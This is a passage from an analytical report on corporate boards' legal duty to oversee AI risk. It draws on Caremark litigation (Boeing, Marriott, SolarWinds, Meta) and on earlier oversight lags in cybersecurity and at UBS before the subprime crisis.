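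Akin's lawyers ask more of boards. They think even well-run companies may lack the minimum reporting system for AI, and scattered lower-level controls are not enough unless the board can see AI risk across the whole company. This is good advice, but as a statement of the law it fits companies where AI is mission critical much better than it fits Corran. No Delaware decision has required every board to have a separate reporting system for AI.

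Eric Pan argued in *Rethinking the Board's Duty to Monitor* (2011) that directors should have to monitor business risk as well as legal compliance. That duty would cover dangerous AI systems that no statute yet addresses. Pickle (2021) thinks *Marchand* has already created a much stricter standard for highly regulated industries, such as food and drugs. If so, AI developers will face that standard only once legislators regulate them as heavily. Other lawyers doubt the change was so large. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), Jones Day stresses Blue Bell's unusual facts and considers Caremark claims as hard to win as ever.

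The case for a stricter duty is strongest where an AI failure would mostly hurt people outside the company, because shareholders have little reason to sue over losses they don't bear. But a derivative suit recovers money for the company, so it protects those outsiders poorly. Judges would also have to decide how much AI risk was reasonable, which the Citigroup court refused to do for mortgages. A narrower rule could avoid this problem by requiring regular reports to the board on certain high-risk systems, since a judge can check whether reports existed without judging the technology.

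Exculpation would also limit the effect of any duty that made mere carelessness a breach. Unless the Delaware legislature changed section 102(b)(7), directors could breach this stricter duty and still owe no damages.

### The United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia

Directors in Ireland, Australia and Britain also have wide freedom to decide how their companies use AI. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines their duty to act in the company's best interests. Irish courts mainly ask whether directors honestly believed they were doing so, while Australian courts apply a more objective test. British law is close to Irish law, but it also requires directors to consider employees, the environment and other interests. The paper finds that decisions to adopt AI are very hard to challenge under either test, and that lawsuits over this duty are extremely rare.

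The protection has limits. In one of the paper's examples, a company tries an AI system in one division, and an audit finds problems. The technology committee's chair knows this but says nothing, and the board approves a wider launch. That director may not have acted in good faith. The others are protected only if they took enough care, which is a separate duty. British courts compare a director with a reasonably diligent person in the same role, and expect more from one with special expertise. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian court found that directors had breached their duty of care by approving accounts with serious errors that they should have noticed themselves. A director who approves AI systems without learning the basics could face a similar argument.

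None of the three countries lets a company exempt its directors from liability for negligence the way Delaware does. If such exemptions were a major cause of the oversight lag, boards in those countries should lag less than American ones. Large European companies disclose board oversight of AI more often than the S&P 100, but most of them are not British or Irish, and the two counts come from different years. A fairer test would compare British and American companies of the same size and industry in the same year. Even then, the difference in liability might be too small to matter, because shareholders in Britain and Ireland rarely sue directors for negligence.

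## How oversight lawsuits have ended

Shareholders of Delaware companies sue over failed oversight more often than shareholders of British or Irish companies, but most of these suits end before anyone testifies. Boeing's shareholders have sued twice, over accidents about five years apart, and the same judge ruled on both suits at the same early stage. The judge let the first proceed but dismissed the second, largely because the board had by then built a system for overseeing safety.

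### Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both times, new software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had not explained the software properly to pilots or regulators.

In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, two public pension funds led a suit against Boeing's directors. When deciding whether to dismiss such a suit, a judge assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021) described a board with five committees, none responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee covered risk in general but focused on financial risk. It never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX, from the plane's development until regulators grounded it in 2019. A director who retired in 2011 had said that the board "doesn't have any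 tools to oversee" safety. Yet the company had a long record of safety problems, including battery fires that led regulators to ground its 787 in 2013.

Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed on both grounds that Delaware law allows: that the board had no system for reporting on airplane safety, and that it had ignored a red flag, the first crash. The directors stressed in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had seen only a partial record. She never ruled on a fuller record because the parties settled that November.

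The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the lawsuit, about a tenth of the more than $2.2 billion in penalties and compensation Boeing had agreed to pay earlier in 2021 to resolve a criminal charge over the 737 MAX. Boeing also agreed to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair, and to give the board regular safety reports.

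Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011 but did not create an airplane safety committee until August 2019, after both crashes. By that measure, oversight lagged approval by eight years, even though the product's dangers were obvious and the company had made aircraft for a century. Shareholders sued in November 2019, so the lawsuit can't have led the board to create the committee, but the settlement made it harder to abolish.

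### The door plug blowout

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Boeing workers had removed the plug's four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put them back. None of the workers on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and they closed this one without an inspection or a record that it had been opened.

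Shareholders sued again, but this time they faced a board with a very different system.

| | Before the 737 MAX crashes | Before the door plug blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for airplane safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee |
| Safety at full board meetings | No regular process | Discussed at every meeting |
| Audit committee's compliance reviews | Did not cover airplane safety | Covered aviation rules every year |
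| Relevant expertise | Many directors came from politics or finance | Safety committee members had backgrounds in engineering, aviation or safety |

Boeing's safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Judging by the numbering of the court exhibits, about 15 of those meetings came before the blowout. Some of the later ones were about the blowout itself, the first within a day of it. The committee received regular reports on known risks, recent incidents and repair work, and Boeing aimed to tell directors about any serious incident within 24 hours.

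The shareholders could no longer argue that the board had no system, so they argued that it had ignored the system's warnings. In 95 pages of their complaint, they described reports to directors about inexperienced workers, faulty parts from suppliers, debris left in aircraft and similar problems. The shareholders called nearly all these reports red flags.

Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the suit on August 13. She had since joined the Delaware Supreme Court but returned to the Court of Chancery to decide this case. To count as a red flag, a report had to do more than make the need to act obvious. She also required that:

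- it reached the directors;
- it showed that the company was breaking the law or heading for serious harm;
- the misconduct it pointed to was similar to what later caused the harm.

Many of the reports failed this test because they described business risks, such as a difficult job market after the pandemic. Others described possible breaches of safety rules, but the shareholders could not connect them to the missing bolts. Zurn called them "yellow flags" at most.

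The shareholders also argued that the board had knowingly set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely and legally. A similar argument had succeeded in 2011 against the directors of Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly broken mine safety laws on purpose. But Boeing's targets broke no law, and the shareholders' complaint showed that Boeing had postponed production increases when problems arose. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, list these delays among the court's reasons for rejecting the claim.

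### Whether good reporting makes aircraft safer

Some of the reports described a problem close to the cause of the accident. Boeing's workers "stamp" each finished step in building a plane as complete, and they sometimes did this incorrectly. The board's committees heard about the problem throughout 2022, along with plans for new training and better software. Directors learned from the 2023 report that the error rate had been steady since 2021 and that these efforts had not yet brought "meaningful improvement". Zurn did not consider this a red flag, because managers were working on the problem and had not told the board that it needed to act.

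Other reports mentioned formal actions by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. According to Boeing's later plea agreement, the FAA had taken numerous actions since 2019 over the company's policy on removing parts, and the door plug had been removed without a record. But the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what the actions in their reports were about. On this point, a director who read about a formal action and never asked the reason for it was legally safer than one who asked and then did nothing.

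The ruling therefore protects directors who regularly hear about the company's central risks and what managers are doing about them, even if the problems don't get better. A board can do this without preventing an accident. After the blowout, the FAA identified 97 alleged breaches of its rules at Boeing and the supplier that built the fuselage, and accident investigators blamed "systemic nonconformance issues".

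In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley recommend detailed board records as a defence against oversight claims. They work for the law firm that represented Boeing and its directors, so their reading of the case is hardly neutral. Their advice is sound for a director worried about being sued, but a company could follow it without making its planes safer.

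The directors have good defenses. A Caremark claim alleges disloyalty, and directors who tried and failed to fix a problem were not disloyal. Treating frank reports as evidence against the people who asked for them would also encourage managers to write vaguer ones. Zurn warned that the shareholders' theory might turn good reporting "into evidence of disloyalty", and she agreed with Boeing's lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". A single accident also cannot show that the new system was useless, since it may have prevented others.

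These replies justify dismissing the suit, but they don't make Boeing's board a good example for other boards. A board that mainly wanted to prevent accidents would have asked in 2023 why two years of work on stamping had achieved so little, and might have slowed production until the errors fell. The FAA capped production at 38 planes a month within three weeks of the blowout.

In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden think the court took a narrower view of red flags than in other recent cases. They compare the decision with a 2025 Regions Bank decision, in which the court let a claim proceed even though the directors had not ignored the warnings. The Regions board had allegedly taken a year and a half to end illegal practices while it looked for a way to replace the revenue. So a board runs a much greater risk of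 liability if it is slow because breaking the law is profitable than if it is slow because its repairs aren't working.

### Two data breaches

Boeing's two cases concerned aircraft safety, which the FAA regulates in great detail. Directors have fared better in cases about computer security, where American law is much less specific.

In 2018 the hotel company Marriott found that hackers had been inside the guest database of Starwood, a chain it had bought two years earlier. Marriott first estimated that the breach exposed the records of up to 500 million guests. Its directors had received reports that parts of Starwood's security needed work, and the shareholders who sued called these reports red flags. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in October 2021, a month after the first Boeing ruling. It accepted that cybersecurity had become a central risk that boards should monitor, but the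 directors had heard about it regularly, and managers had told them that repairs were under way. Zurn relied on this decision in 2026, quoting its statement that a failed attempt at repair "generally cannot implicate bad faith".

Shareholders sued the board of SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, after hackers hid malicious code in an update that as many as 18,000 customers downloaded in 2020. According to the shareholders, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack came to light. One committee had received a briefing in early 2019 but had not passed it on. The Delaware Court of Chancery considered this poor oversight but dismissed the suit in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

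Cybersecurity was at least as important to SolarWinds as food safety was to Blue Bell, the ice cream maker whose directors lost a similar argument in *Marchand*. Unlike in *Marchand*, the shareholders could not show that the company had broken any law. The court treated attacks by outside criminals as a business risk. It noted that no Delaware court had ever held directors liable only for failing to monitor business risk, though it could imagine an extreme case in which they would be.

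Marriott's directors avoided liability because they had a working oversight system, but SolarWinds' directors also avoided it despite having almost no system. Fear of a Caremark claim therefore gives boards very little reason to build oversight sooner for risks that no specific law covers.

### The Meta privacy trial

Facebook, now Meta, had specific legal obligations on privacy because it had settled earlier complaints with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The FTC fined Facebook a record $5 billion.

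Shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other current and former directors and officers, accusing the directors of letting Zuckerberg run an illegal data-harvesting business. They also claimed the board overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, and that he traded shares on inside information. The defendants denied all the claims and said Cambridge Analytica had deceived them.

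The Meta trial began on July 16, 2025. It was the first trial of a Caremark claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. Insurance Journal (2025) reported the terms when they became public in November, and the court approved them in April 2026.

The $190 million came from insurance policies, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. The shareholders had once sought $8 billion, so they got about 2.4% of it. Their lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of the settlement, plus $4.8 million in expenses. If the court granted the full amount, Meta would keep

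$190 million − $57 million − $4.8 million = $128.2 million.

The users whose data leaked get none of this. Meta's board also agreed to new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection.

One of the pension funds that sued called the $190 million settlement the second-largest in a derivative suit in Delaware's history. The settlement also covered the insider trading and FTC claims, so it is hard to tell how much of the money was for poor oversight. The case ended without a judgment, so no court has yet decided, after a full trial, whether a board oversaw a technology well or badly.

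### How often claims survive

Yim and colleagues observe that until a few years ago, judges almost always dismissed Caremark claims at the first stage. Then at least five survived that stage between June 2019 and September 2021. Three were the suits over Blue Bell, Clovis and the 737 MAX. The other two were against directors of Kandi Technologies, which makes parts for electric vehicles, and AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor. All five involved either product safety or compliance with specific legal rules.

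Recent oversight lawsuits have had mixed results. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), from a law firm that advises boards, describes dismissals at several companies since 2023 and other cases that went ahead because shareholders had specific evidence of ignored red flags. In 2025, claims survived against former leaders of Teligent, a generic drug maker that had gone bankrupt. In 2026, a claim against directors of the financial company B. Riley failed.

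These examples don't show how often Caremark claims succeed. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many claims shareholders filed, including those they dropped or settled before a ruling. Even that rate would be weak evidence about an average board, because shareholders mostly sue after a disaster and lawyers working for a share of the winnings choose the strongest cases.

Surviving dismissal matters mainly because shareholders can then question directors under oath and demand their emails, while the company faces years of legal bills and bad publicity. Most defendants would rather settle. Directors seldom pay anything themselves, since the company buys insurance for this purpose, but few would want to go through what Boeing's and Meta's directors did.

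### How shareholders find out what a board knew

To survive dismissal, shareholders need specific facts about what happened in the boardroom. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law helps them get those facts by letting them inspect company records before they sue, provided they have a proper purpose. Shareholders who want to investigate wrongdoing need some evidence that it may have occurred, but they don't have to prove it.

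This right made much of the recent litigation possible, including the suits over Blue Bell and Clovis. Shareholders also obtained board records before the door plug suit, but those records helped the defendants. Delaware judges may read the documents a complaint quotes to check whether it describes them fairly. Boeing's lawyers filed around 150 exhibits, and Zurn used them to show how managers had responded to each problem the shareholders called a red flag.

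In March 2025 the Delaware legislature narrowed the right. KSL describes the pressure on the state at the time, when companies were leaving or threatening to leave because they thought its court favoured shareholders. Shareholders can now normally see only a fixed list of formal records. It includes:

- the minutes of board and committee meetings;
- materials that directors received in connection with actions they took;
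- questionnaires about directors' independence;
- recent annual financial statements.

Emails and text messages are not on the list. If a company lacks proper minutes, a court can order it to hand over something equivalent. The court can also order other specific records, but only if the shareholders show a compelling need and give clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential.

The change makes informal warnings much harder to prove. Corran's chief operating officer, for example, phoned the chair of the audit committee about the chatbot's customs error. If the chair had told nobody and done nothing, shareholders would probably never learn of the call. A written report to the committee would be easier to find. But if directors only noted the report, the company might argue that it need not hand it over because they took no action on it. Courts will have to decide how much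 counts as an action.

Formal records matter more as a result. After the first Boeing ruling, Weil Gotshal (2021) was already advising directors to keep records of their safety oversight that shareholders could inspect, and Debevoise makes the same point about the new law. The best records in the Boeing case described the risk, what had caused a problem, who was responsible for it and what they had done. A board could use such records to check whether a repair had worked. But the company writes its own minutes, often with a lawyer's help, so the law now gives shareholders mainly the documents that directors expected them to read.

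Researchers lose evidence when fewer emails reach the courts, because court opinions that quote board papers are among the few places where outsiders can see how directors oversaw a risk from month to month. Future opinions will contain more from boards' written records and less about what directors privately knew.

### Whether there are too many of these suits

Shiman (2026) argues that Caremark litigation has grown too large. The door plug case gives the argument some support. It named 25 current and former directors and officers, came after oversight claims the shareholders had first brought in a federal court in Virginia, and ended after almost two years with nothing for the shareholders. The suit was meant to recover money for the company, but the company had to produce the records and lose its managers' time, while the plaintiffs' lawyers risked mostly their own hours. If companies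 know that any disaster will bring such a suit, they will spend some of their oversight budget on defending directors instead of preventing the next disaster.

KSL, citing Reuters, reports that the chair of the California teachers' pension fund, which sued Meta's directors, said litigation used well benefits companies and shareholders in the long run. Scott+Scott, one of the law firms that brought the suit, says in *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta* that the case sent a message to even the most powerful directors. Scott+Scott earns fees from these cases, and neither statement comes with evidence that boards changed their behaviour.

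The evidence from Boeing is mixed. The 2021 settlement secured changes that regulators had not demanded, such as requiring directors with relevant expertise. But the most important change, the safety committee, came before the suit, and Boeing was in court again three years after signing the settlement. Counting suits is also a poor way to judge whether there are too many. If most weak claims fail early, judges may already be limiting the harm. A legislature that wanted fewer weak claims could make losing more expensive without hiding evidence from shareholders with strong ones.

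### No ruling on AI

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about oversight of AI. Vice Chancellor Zurn's August 2026 Boeing opinion cites dozens of earlier oversight cases, none of them about AI.

These cases move slowly, so this is not yet a sign that courts will be lenient. The door plug ruling came 31 months after the accident, and the Meta suit took seven years to reach trial. At the pace of the door plug case, a claim over an AI failure in January 2026 would get its first ruling in August 2028.

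The existing cases give some idea of that ruling. At a company that sells only a tightly regulated medical AI system, directors who never asked about its errors would be in much the same position as Boeing's directors in 2021. If criminals tricked a company's AI agent into sending them money, the directors could cite SolarWinds in their defense, even if they had hardly discussed the danger.

The hardest cases would probably be like Boeing's stamping problem. For example, a board might learn that its hiring tool rejects too many older applicants, possibly in breach of discrimination law. Managers might then retrain the tool and report back every quarter, but never quite fix it. Under the 2026 ruling, the directors would have a good defence as long as they believed the repairs were a serious attempt to obey the law. The Regions case suggests they would lose much of that defence if the minutes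 showed that they kept the tool because replacing it would cost too much.

Shareholders may do better by suing over what a company said about its AI. In December 2024 a federal court in Virginia let shareholders pursue claims that Boeing had misled investors about safety before the blowout. Oversight claims over the same accident later failed. Zurn saw no contradiction, since one case concerned Boeing's statements about its oversight and the other concerned the oversight itself. If a company exaggerates its AI testing, its shareholders could likewise be allowed to pursue claims over those statements while their oversight claims fail.

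## Earlier technologies: cybersecurity, structured credit and the year 2000 problem

A Delaware ruling on AI oversight may be years away, but boards have faced new technologies before. Companies did business on the internet for nearly two decades before most large companies' boards paid close attention to its security. The Swiss bank UBS put tens of billions of dollars into complex mortgage securities, and its directors learned the extent of the danger only when the market fell. Boards did better with the year 2000 problem, a fault in how computers stored dates, because many paid for repairs and tracked their progress at the same time.

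### Computer security, 2008 to 2015

In 2008 CyLab, a cybersecurity research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 703 people on the boards of US-listed companies, most of them independent directors. Thirteen years after Amazon and eBay opened for business, only 36% said that their board had any direct involvement in overseeing information security.

Two years later, CyLab questioned 66 directors and senior executives at Fortune 1000 companies. IndustryWeek's *Boards, C-level Execs Not Adequately Involved in Governance Over IT Risks* reported that 61% never reviewed security budgets, up from 40% in 2008. The rise is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but the 2010 group included more executives, who may not know what a board committee reviews. Schwartz (2010), in *Corporate Boards Weak On Security, But Improving*, noted a more basic problem in the same survey. More than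 half of the companies had no full-time chief information security officer, so their boards had nobody whose whole job was to answer questions about security.

The surveys of 2012 and 2015 covered the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies. Jody Westby, the lead author, ran the 2015 survey at the Georgia Tech Information Security Center. In 2012, 33% of 108 respondents said their boards were actively addressing computer security. In 2015, 63% of 121 respondents said so, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is being taken seriously around the globe*. Half of the boards reviewed security budgets, and 46% of respondents had taken part in a test of the security plan.

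Some of the apparent progress came from a change in who was surveyed. The share of boards with a risk committee separate from the audit committee rose from 8% in 2008 to 53% in 2015, but the 2008 survey was American and the 2015 survey was global. Almost every Asian board in the 2015 survey had such a committee, compared with 42% of North American boards, so the fair comparison is between 8% and 42%. Even 42% looks high compared with the 11% Spencer Stuart found for S&P 500 boards in 2025, so the 2015 survey may have included an unusually large number of banks.

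In Asia, 98% of boards had a risk committee, but only 38% were actively addressing computer security, the same share as in 2012. Counting committees can therefore overstate how much oversight boards provide.

### Target and Equifax

In November and December 2013, hackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the contact details of up to 70 million customers from Target, an American retail chain. Target had recently installed a $1.6 million system to detect such attacks. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reported in 2014 that the company had apparently failed to respond to several of the system's automatic warnings. They wrote mostly about missed chances to stop the hackers and little about directors.

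The proxy adviser ISS recommended voting against seven of the ten directors because it thought two board committees should have watched this risk more closely. Shareholders re-elected all ten, and a court dismissed the shareholder suits in 2016. The chief executive and the chief information officer had resigned by then. NYSE and Veracode's *Cybersecurity in the Boardroom* (2015) describes their resignations as a sign that companies no longer blamed only the security chief.

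Westby told Business Insurance that the events at Target, including the failed campaign against its directors and the lawsuits, had driven the rise in board attention. "Much of it is self-interest," she said. Her explanation fits the timing, and directors in 2015 didn't yet know that the suits would fail. But attention rose almost as much in Europe, from 19% of boards to 58%, as in North America, from 40% to 85%, and European directors had much less reason to fear American shareholder lawsuits. News of a disaster at a well-run rival may have been enough to get boards' attention, which would fit Cyert and March's theory that companies look for solutions only after a failure.

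Equifax, which collects credit records on most American adults, had better oversight on paper. Its board had a technology committee whose responsibilities included information security. In March 2017 the US government warned of a flaw in a common piece of web software. Equifax's security staff told colleagues to fix it within 48 hours, but one system went unrepaired. From May to July, hackers used the flaw to take data on about 147 million people.

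Congressional investigators traced the Equifax breach to problems that had started years earlier. Majority staff of the House oversight committee reported in 2018 that the breach was entirely preventable. They said Equifax had begun an aggressive growth strategy in 2005, acquiring many companies and ending up with a complicated mix of old systems. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that an internal audit in 2015 had found more than 8,500 known flaws overdue for repair. Equifax never ran a follow-up audit to check whether it had fixed them.

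The board also learned of the breach late. Staff noticed suspicious traffic on July 29, and the chief executive, Richard Smith, heard about it two days later. He told the lead director on August 22, and the full board met about it on August 24 and 25. Smith told Congress that he had learned only in mid-August that hackers had probably taken consumers' data. Even so, the board would have heard at least several days earlier under a two-day reporting rule like Corran's.

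In June 2018 Equifax accepted an order from eight state banking regulators that required its directors to approve a written risk assessment and improve their oversight of information security and internal audit. In a 2019 settlement worth at least $575 million, the Federal Trade Commission required the board or a committee to certify every year that the company was following the settlement's security requirements. A board committee had been responsible for security for years, but regulators had to tell directors to do much of the work that makes such a committee useful.

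### From disclosure to duties

The SEC's staff published guidance on cybersecurity disclosure in 2011, but the agency had no specific rule until July 2023. Listed companies must now describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cybersecurity risk, name any committee responsible and explain how it learns of the risk. They must also report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to investors. The rule doesn't require boards to oversee cybersecurity, so a company could comply by disclosing that its directors don't, though most lawyers would advise against doing so.

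The rule was still in force in November 2026, but it may not keep its present form. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, invited comments on the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, with the aim of removing requirements that produce immaterial information. Gharia (2026), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, describes the reply from five financial trade associations. They want the SEC to rescind the cybersecurity requirements or narrow them a great deal. They argue that:

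- the rule singles out one risk among many;
- descriptions of a company's defences can help attackers;
- the four-day deadline diverts people who are still fighting an attack;
- companies have settled on similar boilerplate, which tells investors little.

These associations represent companies that would have less work if the rule were removed. Their complaint about boilerplate is still plausible, because lawyers have a reason to meet a disclosure rule by copying wording that has caused no trouble elsewhere. A similar rule for AI would probably produce boilerplate too.

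Researchers may soon have fewer risk disclosures to read. Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would let about 81% of reporting companies omit risk factors from their filings. These small companies make up only 6.5% of the market by value, but their AI oversight is the hardest to see. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by September 2026.

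The EU's NIS2 directive regulates the board's work directly. It requires the management bodies of companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health care to approve cybersecurity measures, oversee their implementation and take training. National law must also allow regulators or courts to hold members of these bodies liable for violations. EU countries had until October 2024 to write these duties into national law, but most missed the deadline.

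A second EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It gives the management body final responsibility for information technology risks and requires it to set and regularly review the budget for withstanding computer failures and attacks. The same people therefore have to deal with both the spending and the oversight.

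Germany's version of NIS2 puts the duties of the "management body" on a company's executives, not on its supervisory board. A European company can therefore comply while its outside directors know little more than before.

### Twenty years, or perhaps nine

If the lag in cybersecurity began when companies started selling over the internet in about 1995, the main steps were as follows.

| Date | Step | Years after 1995 |
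|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 36% of American respondents report any direct board involvement | 13 |
| 2012 | 33% of respondents worldwide say their boards actively address the risk | 17 |
| 2015 | 63% say so | 20 |
| 2023 | The SEC requires companies to describe board oversight | 28 |
| 2024–2025 | NIS2 and DORA impose duties on management bodies | 29–30 |

By this count, most large companies' boards took between 17 and 20 years to give security active attention. Starting in 1995 may be unfair, because early websites held little worth stealing. A California law that took effect in 2003 made breaches public and expensive by requiring companies to tell people about stolen data. The lag from 2003 is nine to 12 years. Regulators took about a decade after the Target breach to write rules about boards.

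Boards seem to have begun overseeing AI much faster than they did with cybersecurity. Grant Thornton's survey suggests that about half had made AI part of their ongoing oversight little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Existing cybersecurity oversight probably helped, because an audit committee that already hears from a security chief every quarter can add AI to the same meeting, and companies already keep lists of their software for security purposes. The lag between spending and oversight also depends on when AI spending started. Banks and online retailers used machine learning for years before ChatGPT, and if their spending on it began in 2012, the lag is already longer than the shortest estimate for cybersecurity.

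Boards appear to discuss AI less often than they discussed cybersecurity. eWeek's *Cyber-Security Is a Top Priority in Corporate Boardrooms* reports that 35% of the 184 public company directors in the NYSE and Veracode survey discussed security at every meeting, and 46% at most meetings. In Protiviti's late 2025 survey, 26% of respondents said their boards discussed AI at every meeting, though the respondents included executives.

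The risks of AI resemble those of cybersecurity. Both come with software that a company buys for other reasons, change every few months, and can hurt customers who had no say. Directors also depend on a few specialists to understand them. But a data breach is a recognisable event, and the law often requires the company to announce it. A hiring tool can reject good applicants for years without anyone noticing, so AI may produce fewer clear disasters that alert other boards to the risk.

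Companies also buy security to prevent losses, whereas they buy AI mainly to make or save money. Boards therefore discuss AI sooner, but often to decide how fast to expand its use.

### UBS and its growth plan

Cybersecurity risk was a side effect of doing business online, and boards could say it had grown without their noticing. At UBS, however, directors had approved the strategy that included the dangerous structured credit business, and the bank had a large department for measuring risk.

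The business was structured credit, in which banks pool loans and sell claims on the payments. One product, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), pooled slices of earlier mortgage securities and divided the pool into new slices. Owners of the top slice, called super senior, were paid first. Rating agencies gave this slice their highest grade, AAA, even when the underlying loans were subprime.

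UBS's strategy for 2006 to 2010 called for much higher revenue without a large change in risk. The investment bank was to catch up with its rivals, especially in trading bonds and similar securities. Outside consultants had recommended expansion, and The Recapitulator (2008), a blog, found it astonishing that nobody at a Swiss bank had resisted them. According to UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders, the group never specifically decided to increase its exposure to subprime mortgages. The exposure grew inside businesses it had decided to expand, much as Corran's chatbot was part of a technology budget.

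The bank's regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, investigated this account and confirmed it. Its report *Subprime Crisis* (2008) describes a board that set very ambitious targets for profit and market position while staying conservative about risk. UBS repeatedly turned down requests for higher risk limits and for particular risky loans, so it did have oversight. But ambitious targets combined with strict limits probably pushed money towards whatever the bank's measures treated as safe.

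Super senior slices looked extremely safe but paid so little interest that they were hard to sell, so the traders who assembled CDOs kept these top slices and sold the rest. Suppose a bank makes ten CDOs of $1 billion each and keeps a top slice of 60% from each. It has earned fees on $10 billion of deals and is left with $6 billion of securities that few investors want. UBS had built up $50 billion of super senior slices by the time the market began to fall.

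### Limits and reports that did not keep up

UBS's main risk measure used past price movements to estimate possible losses. For AAA securities it used five years of data in which prices had hardly moved, so even a huge holding used up little of the bank's risk limit. The traders also bought protection against losses, but UBS told shareholders that this typically covered only losses up to 2% to 4% of the value of its largest group of these positions. If UBS had protected the whole $50 billion against losses of up to 4%, it could have recovered $2 billion, compared with the $21.7 billion it wrote off.

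A cap on the size of UBS's balance sheet would have worked without anyone having to judge the quality of the securities. Senior managers discussed one in 2005 because the bank was growing quickly. In March 2007 a risk subcommittee rejected hard limits for the time being, and UBS didn't introduce them until the middle of that year.

Meanwhile, the investment bank could borrow from its parent at favourable rates that didn't depend on what it bought. If traders borrowed at 5% to buy securities paying 5.2%, a $50 billion holding would earn $100 million a year. The eventual loss equalled 217 years of that income. UBS acknowledged in its report to shareholders that bonuses didn't properly distinguish a trader's skill from profits due to cheap funding. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of rewarding only the work that an employer can measure, since the income was visible every year but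 the risk became visible only when the loss occurred.

Reports to UBS's senior management stayed optimistic until mid-2007. The regulator found that the bank's systems generated a great deal of information but didn't pick out the facts that would have revealed the danger. Some rivals had begun to reduce their exposure in the third quarter of 2006, but in May 2007 the managers of UBS's bond business were still planning to expand and wrote that they would need much higher risk limits.

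### The cost of finding out in August

UBS didn't understand the extent of its exposure until the beginning of August 2007. By then it could no longer sell the securities without large losses. Its subprime write-downs came to $18.7 billion in 2007 and another $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The regulator put the total at about $42.8 billion by the middle of 2008, far more than at most competitors. BBC News' *UBS admits errors to shareholders* (2008) reported that the chairman, Marcel Ospel, lost his job as a result. In October the Swiss government put 6 billion francs of capital into UBS, and the central bank agreed to take over up to $60 billion of assets that UBS could not easily sell.

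The length of the lag depends on which commitment of money is counted as the start. Varma's *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* quotes UBS's account of a portfolio it created in late 2002 or early 2003. The bank had lowered its own credit rating for Japan, so its treasury traders had to cut their holdings of Japanese government debt, and they moved into American asset-backed securities. The hard limits of mid-2007 came about four and a half years after that portfolio was created and about a year and a half after the 2006 plan began. Losses or the threat of them led to those limits, after years of reports had not.

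The regulator found no evidence that managers at UBS had knowingly taken excessive risks to get bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The people who supplied the reports seem to have believed them, which counts against Adams and Ferreira's picture of a chief executive who hides information from a tough board.

The regulator also said that nobody could have foreseen the practical consequences of the subprime crisis. It had some interest in that conclusion, because it had supervised UBS throughout and admitted that supervisors had missed the danger too. The rivals that cut their exposure in 2006 only had to worry about American house prices earlier than UBS did, not foresee the whole crisis.

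Three features of this history could recur with AI. Companies are again chasing rivals they think are ahead. Directors approve growth in general terms, while the risk builds up in the details. And a rule based on labels can lead people to seek whichever label suits them. If a company sends only "high-risk" AI systems to a committee for review, managers with a deadline will find reasons to classify theirs as medium-risk.

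UBS could also measure its exposure in dollars, which few boards can do with AI. A single cap on total holdings would have limited the damage even if every rating was wrong. No comparable total exists for AI. A company can count its chatbots, hiring tools and route planners, but the count doesn't measure how much harm they could do. On the other hand, most companies can switch off a bad chatbot in an afternoon, while UBS was stuck with securities that nobody would buy.

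### Spending and oversight before the year 2000

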